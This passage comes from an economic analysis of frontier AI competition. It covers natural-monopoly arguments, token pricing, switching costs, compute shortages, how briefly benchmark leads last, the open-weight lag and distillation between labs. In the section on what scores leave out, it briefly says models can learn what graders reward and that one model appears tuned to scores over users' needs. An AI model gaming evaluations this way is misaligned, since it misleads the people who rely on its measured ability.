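for any way of dividing the work. If training costs *K* and every task costs the same to serve, two developers pay *K* twice to do what one could do by paying it once. Frontier AI passes this test almost automatically, so the real dispute is about how much the duplication matters.

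Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few companies control most of what applications depend on. They want governments to regulate before those companies become entrenched. Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, because the average cost of a query falls as more queries share the cost of training, and because data from users improves the product and attracts more users, much as in Sytsma's model.

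*Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an early version of Korinek and Vipra's paper that Brookings published in September 2023, added that one model can serve many industries, so a company that makes models for several uses can serve them at lower cost than a group of specialists. RAND's 2024 paper *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapts them to how developers make models, and applies them to the market for pre-trained models.

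When Korinek and Vipra first wrote, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By the time they revised their work in November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that labs will keep catching up in this way. It cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $250 million in 16 months.

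They also argue that a follower can get close to the leader with much less computing, because performance improves slowly with added computing. For example, if a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of computing, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing has only 12% more error. That percentage doesn't measure how much the difference matters to a buyer, as the 50-step job shows.

Goldstein and Salib's claim that training is cheap relative to the market is less convincing. They compare GPT-5's training cost of perhaps $1 billion with about $5 billion a year for serving users and more than $10 billion in revenue. But one training run is a small part of what a developer must spend to stay at the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's research in the four months before GPT-5's release cost about five times as much as the training run.

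The essay's best-known example of a cheap follower, DeepSeek, has a similar problem. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, which excludes the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib reply that now that the research exists, anyone can train an equally good model for about that much. This is a good argument about the price of last year's capability, but a follower that wants to keep pace must keep paying for research or finding someone to copy.

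Goldstein and Salib's case against a data advantage is stronger. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires well-designed virtual environments more than records of users' conversations. Even where user data helps, each addition helps less as a company collects more. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if this benefit shrinks fast enough, a lagging firm can gain the most from additional data. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter more again as developers train models on a wider range of work.

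The market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, reports that its concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so two equal firms would score 5,000 and five equal firms would score 2,000.

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, investors would do poorly. In one scenario they describe, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but have a profit margin of only 1%, about the same as American grocery stores. Each makes $100 billion in profit, in a world economy of $672 trillion. A natural monopoly could be much more profitable, but only for the company that survives. Korinek and Vipra point to digital platforms in the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years before a few became dominant and earned monopoly profits.

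### Selling applications instead of tokens

In *Up the Stack*, a mid-2026 essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of tokens to fall towards the marginal cost of producing them. They think selling access to models comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. At least three companies have similar models and costs, any of them can serve customers anywhere, and routing software lets a customer change models with little work. Hundreds of public tests also let customers see how alike the models are.

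They support this with the history of six industries that needed huge infrastructure investments. In railways, electricity, telecommunications and aviation, most of the value went to customers and to businesses built on top. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4% of revenue as net profit, often less than their cost of capital. Cloud computing did better because it made switching providers costly for customers, and chip manufacturing did better because one company, TSMC, came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. But Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, more than competition, kept profits down in railways, electricity and telecommunications.

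By one calculation, selling more wouldn't make up for thin margins. To recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. Frontier developers don't have to recover all of it, because cloud companies and other investors will fund much of the infrastructure, but they will have to cover their share through the rent they pay for computing.

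Unlike many sceptics, Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape price competition by selling applications. ChatGPT and Claude Code are harder to replace than the models underneath them because they accumulate a customer's documents and working habits. A "digital worker" that knew every team in a company would be harder still to replace. For some tasks, such as writing or advice, buyers can't easily judge quality even after the work is done, so they may stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with lawyers.

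The two halves of this argument are hard to combine. If tokens sell at marginal cost, an independent software company can buy an equally good model for about what it costs the developer to run its own. The developer then has no cost advantage in applications, and it competes with companies such as Microsoft that already have the customers and their data. Its profit would have to come from being good at software. A developer could avoid this by keeping its best model for its own products, and Narayanan and Kapur cite the researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that frontier labs will let their token businesses decay for this reason. But this works only while the developer's best model is better than anything its competitors can buy.

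The forecast is also about a mature industry, after improvements from ever-larger training runs have slowed. Until then, a developer can keep pulling ahead of its rivals in quality, and Narayanan and Kapur's argument doesn't rule out good margins in the meantime.

### Preferences and switching costs

Two models can be equally good overall and still suit different people. Goldstein and Salib mention users who find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and buyers who want one model for mathematics and another for code. Suppose buyers are spread evenly between those who would pay $1 more for one model and those who would pay $1 more for the other. In the standard economic model, each developer charges $1 above marginal cost, because a price cut wins over only the buyers who were nearly indifferent. If the marginal cost is $2, both charge $3 even though neither model is better. This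 margin can survive a rival catching up on quality if buyers' preferences last from one generation of models to the next.

Switching costs also let a developer charge more than its rival. If moving to another model would cost a customer $1,000 and they expect to run 10,000 tasks, the current supplier can charge up to ten cents more per task than a rival before the customer leaves. But captured customers are valuable, so rivals will offer discounts to win new ones. If the developers are otherwise identical, these early discounts can cancel out all the extra profit they expect to earn later. Switching costs are most profitable for a developer that already has customers who chose it for a reason other than discounts, such as having the best model at the time.

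*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies how hard a developer chooses to compete for a customer over two periods. In the first period, an incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights it gives others to adapt it. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, then adapts the model and sells the result to users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

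Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. It also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, since the deployer can reuse published tools and methods. Against this, the deployer learns how to work with the incumbent's model by using it, and in the basic version none of that learning transfers. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the incumbent keeps the deployer when

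strength of learning × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The incumbent's best choice depends on how strong learning is. The table applies the formulas to an example from Xu and colleagues, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5 and the low fee is 0.5.

| Strength of learning | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness (at most 1.5) | Second-period supplier | Incumbent's total fees |
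|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant | 7.81 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | Incumbent | 8.05 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.00 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee and doesn't try to keep the customer. When learning is stronger, it keeps the fee high but restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to switch, and the incumbent can then be fairly open again. A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire, because an incumbent that can't keep the customer has no reason to offer the low fee.

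Even the successful incumbent charges only the low fee in the second period. Xu and colleagues assume that learning is too weak for any incumbent to keep the deployer at the high fee, and they leave out training costs and differences in capability. Their model is therefore better evidence that developers can keep customers than that they can profit from them. Keeping the deployer is harder if it can take some of its experience to another AI model.

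### Shortages and gluts

Bertrand's price war also depends on each developer being able to serve the whole market. Suppose two developers offer identical models, and customers want 100 million tasks a month and will pay up to $10 for each. Each task costs $2 to serve, and each developer has enough chips for 60 million a month. If one charges $2 and sells out, the other can charge $10 for the remaining 40 million tasks and earn $320 million. Selling 60 million tasks earns that much only if the price is at least $7.33, so neither developer will cut its price below that. The economist Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that prices in such a market may never settle. In this example, they move between about $7.33 and $10.

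The developers in this example have 20% more capacity than they need, but their margins are still very large. The lowest price worth charging would fall to $2.89 if each could serve 90 million tasks, and to $2 if each could serve all 100 million. New data centres could therefore reduce prices sharply even if the models stayed the same.

Forecasters disagree about how long the current computing shortage will last. SemiAnalysis expects it to keep developers' gross margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end it. They compare the shortage to that of American railways, which earned an estimated 15% a year through 1860 while demand exceeded capacity. Construction then caught up with demand, and many of the companies went bankrupt.

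Developers don't necessarily collect the profit from a shortage, either. A developer that rented chips cheaply before the shortage can keep the extra revenue when token prices rise. One that has to rent more chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, pays much of that revenue to the chips' owner.

A glut of computing capacity could push prices below the price in Bertrand's model if developers must pay for chips whether or not they use them. Serving another customer on an idle chip then costs almost nothing, so prices can fall below the full cost of computing, and developers could recover neither their chip rent nor their training costs. Anthropic's computing commitments are large enough to make this a serious risk if demand is weaker than expected.

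Losses don't always drive companies out quickly. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on chemical producers in which unprofitable firms mostly survived outside the Gulf Coast, where distance protected them from competitors. On the Gulf Coast, stronger price competition seems to have pushed out older and less efficient plants sooner. Distance gives AI developers little protection, but some have rich parent companies or patient investors who can keep them in the market for years despite losses.

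## How long a lead in capability lasts

A developer can charge extra for a better model only until a rival matches it. How long that takes is hard to measure, because developers release models at different times and testers rarely run every model on the same tests.

### Putting models on one scale

According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scored answers. Epoch combines the scores by adapting item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. A plain average wouldn't work because few models have taken every test, and 60% on a hard test is more impressive than 60% on an easy one.

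*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)])

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

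Suppose *a* is 0.1 for three benchmarks of different difficulty. The formula gives these expected scores for a model at 169 and a model at 174:

| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 169 | Model at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| 150 | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| 170 | 47.5% | 59.9% |

The same five-point gap almost disappears on the easy benchmark and is obvious on the hard one.

Epoch sets the scale of its Capabilities Index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two (*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*). A five-point difference is therefore a quarter of the gap between those models, but a model at 174 isn't "3% better" than one at 169. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

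### From points to months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 174 in its newsletter two days later. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

Fable 5.2's lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, Epoch rated OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it, and both models were at the top of its index when Hong (2026) tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

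The four-month figure compared Fable 5.2 with a model that OpenAI had released in September, and OpenAI must have been close to finishing its next one. If two developers both improve steadily by 14 points a year and each releases a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months, each new model will be 2.3 points ahead of the rival's latest. First place will change hands every two months, even though neither developer is ahead in its research. So changes of first place are weak evidence about whose research is ahead, but better evidence about revenue, because customers can only buy what a developer has released.

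The scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the later figure, probably because Epoch AI periodically updates the data behind the index. At the trend rate, three points equal about two and a half months of progress, more than half of the lead that Fable 5.2 seemed to have.

### Who has led since GPT-5

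The table shows which model ranked first from August 2025 onward. The 2025 rows are based on Sevilla and colleagues' judgement that Gemini 3 Pro arguably passed GPT-5 within three months, and on *AI Roundup 148*, which covers OpenAI's response. The 2026 rows are based on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also combines many benchmarks. The April scores come from the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Other models may have led briefly between the dates shown.

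| Date | Model in first place | Time until a rival caught up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | About three months |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | About a month, if GPT-5.2 counts as level |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Less than seven weeks from this date |
| 17 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind a month later |
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Less than a month |
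| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | About two weeks |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Still three points ahead on 17 November, but level on Epoch's index |

Google's two-week lead in October was worth even less than its length suggests. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that the public couldn't yet use Gemini 4 Carbon when it took first place.

The September result depended on the choice of tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 led it 66 to 61, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber. Four days later, Artificial Analysis dropped a test that had become too easy and added new ones, which narrowed the lead to 57 to 55. Another revision three days later tied the models at 53, though neither model had changed. At that score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

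Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how long Fable is allowed to think. Fable scored 65 at its maximum effort setting, while Astra scored 62. At a lower setting, Fable also scored 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Different models also lead at different kinds of work, which a single ranking doesn't show. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, but lost to it on a long coding test, 61.2% to 69.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra later came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in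 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) likewise found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in coding. Because so much of Anthropic's growth has come from programmers, a lead in coding may be worth more to the company than first place overall.

### A crowded frontier with different strengths

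Models can become equally good overall without becoming interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies when models converge in overall quality and when they become interchangeable.

In their model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as mathematics and writing. A production function, which can differ between developers, turns the investment into capability. The developer's payoff is

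average over rivals of Σ *w*ₖ σ(own capability in skill *k* − rival's capability in skill *k*) − cost of investment

The function σ turns a difference in capability into a chance of winning a head-to-head comparison, and *w*ₖ is the weight that evaluators give to skill *k*. Developers with the same production function can settle on identical models. In one worked example, two developers have opposite strengths. Each gets four times as much from investing in its stronger skill as in the other, so it invests only in the stronger one. But different production functions don't guarantee different models, because the shared scoring can still pull developers towards the same mix of skills.

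Raman and colleagues prove that the gaps in every skill eventually disappear if further investment brings ever smaller gains and developers who are behind keep making up a sufficient share of their gap. Without the first condition, a gap can remain. If a follower makes up a third of its gap each round while the leader gains a steady five points, the gap settles at 15 points. It closes completely only if the leader's gains shrink towards zero. The first condition therefore rules out the kind of self-improvement that could produce a single winner.

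The evidence comes from ratings on LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the leader's advantage fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. On the usual rating scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of comparisons.

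Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every ten points that a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next flagship model gained 4.8 more points there. Some of this could have been luck, since a model with an unluckily low rating seems further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to improve more than it did. Correcting for this barely changed the result.

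Some differences between developers still lasted. After allowing for each developer's overall strength, 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than expected from its overall rating. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar relative strengths and weaknesses, so specialisation may do little to protect either from the other. Developers as a whole have also become less specialised recently.

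Arena ratings probably exaggerate the convergence. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters have little basis for choosing between them, even if one is much better at a week-long programming task. Raman and colleagues also found that usage spread out on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Its effective number of developers (the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This suggests that customers do find more models acceptable, although OpenRouter handles only part of the market and its users can switch unusually easily.

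### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between closed and open-weight models is another measure of how long a lead lasts. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka takes the day a developer published an open model's weights and looks back to the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as high. Raschka uses one fixed version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, so that changes to the tests can't move the result. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the work, gives these figures:

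| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other estimates are mostly in the same range. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its own index and later estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

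Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but 93 days behind by 3 December, when there was still no better open model. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so measuring only on release days gives the lowest estimate.

An open model can also match a closed model's older score and still trail the current leader. In yaroslavvb's data, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60. Epoch's three-month average lag similarly corresponded to a gap of about seven points, or six months of progress at the long-run trend. Leading models improve in jumps, so using an average rate to convert points into months can be off by a factor of two. The four-month estimate for Fable 5.2 has the same weakness.

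The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open-model developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tests may cover skills that open models lack. How the tests are weighted can matter as much. On Raschka's scale, Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with GPT-4o by July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o's launch. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averaged four tests and found that open models had only caught up with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo that month and didn't match GPT-4o until December, about seven months after its release.

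Four months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on public tests, but a customer with an unfamiliar problem would probably find them further behind. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at seven months, which is a different comparison because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

This evidence doesn't show open models steadily catching up with closed ones. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's figure for the average gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025. The gap then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved. In *Prediction*, Dborin predicted that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model scored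 337 on the Progress Index and Fable 5.2 scored 368.

### What the scores leave out

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, they look more alike than they are. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the hardest version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A later model can't show much improvement on either. New tests reveal the differences again but make scores from different months hard to compare.

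Tuning models to the tests can hide a gap in capability or make one appear where none exists. Artificial Analysis raised the share of unpublished tests in its index from 20% to 45% in its September revisions to make memorised answers less useful. Private questions don't remove the problem entirely, since a model can also learn what graders tend to reward. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this and poor at working out what a user wants. He found that most user feedback on it was negative despite its high scores.

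Short tests barely measure the reliability that long projects require. In June, Artificial Analysis gave models 91 tasks from multi-week office projects, with thousands of emails, messages and data files to search. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Models have improved since, but in November Hong tried six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two models could score the same on the index and still need very different amounts of supervision.

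Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, so they would miss any larger lead that a developer keeps to itself.

### When a small gap is worth paying for

Buyers often care more about failures than successes. In the earlier example, a five-point lead raises the score on the middle benchmark only from 87.0% to 91.7%, but it cuts failures by more than a third. If each failure costs $50 of an employee's time to find and fix, the better model saves about $2.35 per task, which could easily exceed the cost of running the model.

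However, Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses. Anthropic itself recommends Opus for most tasks, and Fable is for hard, complicated or long ones.

On a task that doesn't get harder, a lead also ends permanently. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the research firm RedMonk took the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard for "good enough" and judged that open models reached it between April and July 2026. By that standard, for five to eight months only the leading developers had models good enough for everyday work. To keep charging a premium, they have to keep making new kinds of work possible. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models have done so thus far.

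No model in the table of leaders stayed clearly ahead of its rivals for much more than three months, but GPT-5 needed about ten months to break even. At that pace, a model has to earn most of its money from customers who stay after a rival has caught up.

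## What rivals can learn from a model's outputs

Rivals catch up quickly partly because selling a model reveals what it can do. A release proves that a capability is possible, so competitors know they aren't working on a dead end. They can also get hints from the model's behaviour about how its developer achieved the result, and they can train their own models on its answers. The developer can hide some of the hints and restrict who gets the answers, but it can't hide that the capability exists once it sells the model.

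### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%.

The announcement also gave competitors a direction for their own research. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before its answer), and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. It published several chains of thought as examples. But it didn't describe the algorithm or the training problems, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

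Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview and let users read its reasoning in full. The model solved 52.5% of AIME problems, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The full R1 followed in January 2025 with downloadable weights and scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the finished o1.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then published much of what OpenAI had kept back. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm scored each one by

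advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 solutions are right, each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This method doesn't require example solutions to learn from. This training alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and later stages made its writing more readable and broadened its skills.

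The paper also describes two approaches that worked poorly: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. Reports of such failures can save competitors a lot of computing.

It is hard to say how much DeepSeek owed to o1. The timing suggests some influence, but DeepSeek's researchers had published their algorithm early in 2024, months before o1 came out. Seeing o1 probably gave them confidence that the approach would justify using a large number of chips.

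OpenAI's outputs may have helped too. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. It also tried its method on a small mathematics model from August 2024, before any o1 output existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. So the method works without o1's outputs, although this doesn't prove that R1's training data contained none.

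Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the developers with the most computing power. Other developers can still replicate those innovations. DeepSeek's R1 made that easier because its licence lets anyone train new models on its outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The usual steps are these:

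1. The developer chooses a skill and collects problems that require it.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably showing its reasoning.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or comparing results with known solutions.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. The developer tests the student on new problems, and often continues with reinforcement learning.

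In step 4, training minimises the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 2.3 to the total if the student assigned it a 10% chance, and 0.2 if the student assigned it 80%.

The original distillation method, which Google researchers published in 2015, used more information. If the teacher model gave three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the student model was trained to match all three numbers. A rival that buys answers usually sees only the word the teacher picked. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says today's practice is better described as making synthetic data.

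Developers also distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, April 2026). Google can see all the probabilities its own models produce, so it should learn more from each answer than an outsider could.

A teacher model can also write new problems or grade the student model's attempts. These uses may be more valuable to a strong follower, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

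### What carries over and what doesn't

In 2023 many people thought imitation had already worked. Several models trained on ChatGPT conversations, including Koala, the $100 chatbot in Sernau's memo, had done well in people's ratings. To test how much such models had really learned, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They then asked about 70 people to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

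The imitation models did no better on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving than before the training, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on general conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, it used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%.

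Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the same model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT raised its score to 27, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer with a much stronger base model was fairly safe from copying, but a company whose only advantage was its fine-tuning data was more exposed.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much the method has improved since then. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 examples, then trained smaller open models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

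| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The largest student in the table performed nearly as well as R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters. It did far better than the same base model did after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. But it failed 36% more mathematics problems than R1 did.

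The results differ from those of 2023 probably because the base models were much stronger and the training data included complete reasoning, not just polished answers. The tests also favour distillation, because all three have answers a computer can check and resemble the problems in the training data. They don't measure whether a student can run a week-long project as well as its teacher.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) helps explain why some student models learn more than others. It measured how often a student could finish a correct solution when given the beginning. Success rose from 71% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 1.7 billion and 92% at 4 billion. Most of the improvement was on solutions that the smallest student couldn't follow. But the larger students also gained less from distillation, because they could already do more of the work themselves. If this holds for much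 larger models, rivals close to the frontier have less to gain from copying than those far behind it.

Students also pick up their teachers' weaknesses. In an experiment in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), learning from a science model raised a student's score on the target tasks from 19.3 to 31.3. An overspecialised version of the teacher raised the score further but made the student much worse at other tasks, as that teacher was too. In another test, a specialist teacher with 8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 14 billion. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that the strongest teacher may not be the best for a small student. A rival may therefore get most of what it needs from a model much weaker than the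 best on sale.

### Allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that rivals were distilling their models. Mahmood testified that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to Congress. Lawfare reported that Google had described one case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding, using software tools and working as an agent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to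 the new model within 24 hours.

At an assumed ten cents each, sixteen million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. DeepSeek's share of those exchanges was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train the models it distilled from R1. Unless Anthropic missed most of the activity, Claude's answers can have been only a small part of DeepSeek's training data.

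In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used such data for both V3 and R1. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of that data.

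CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, inferring this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. That inference is weak. Even ten billion distilled tokens would equal less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. But good reasoning examples are worth far more per token than ordinary web pages, so counting tokens can't show how much they improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them.

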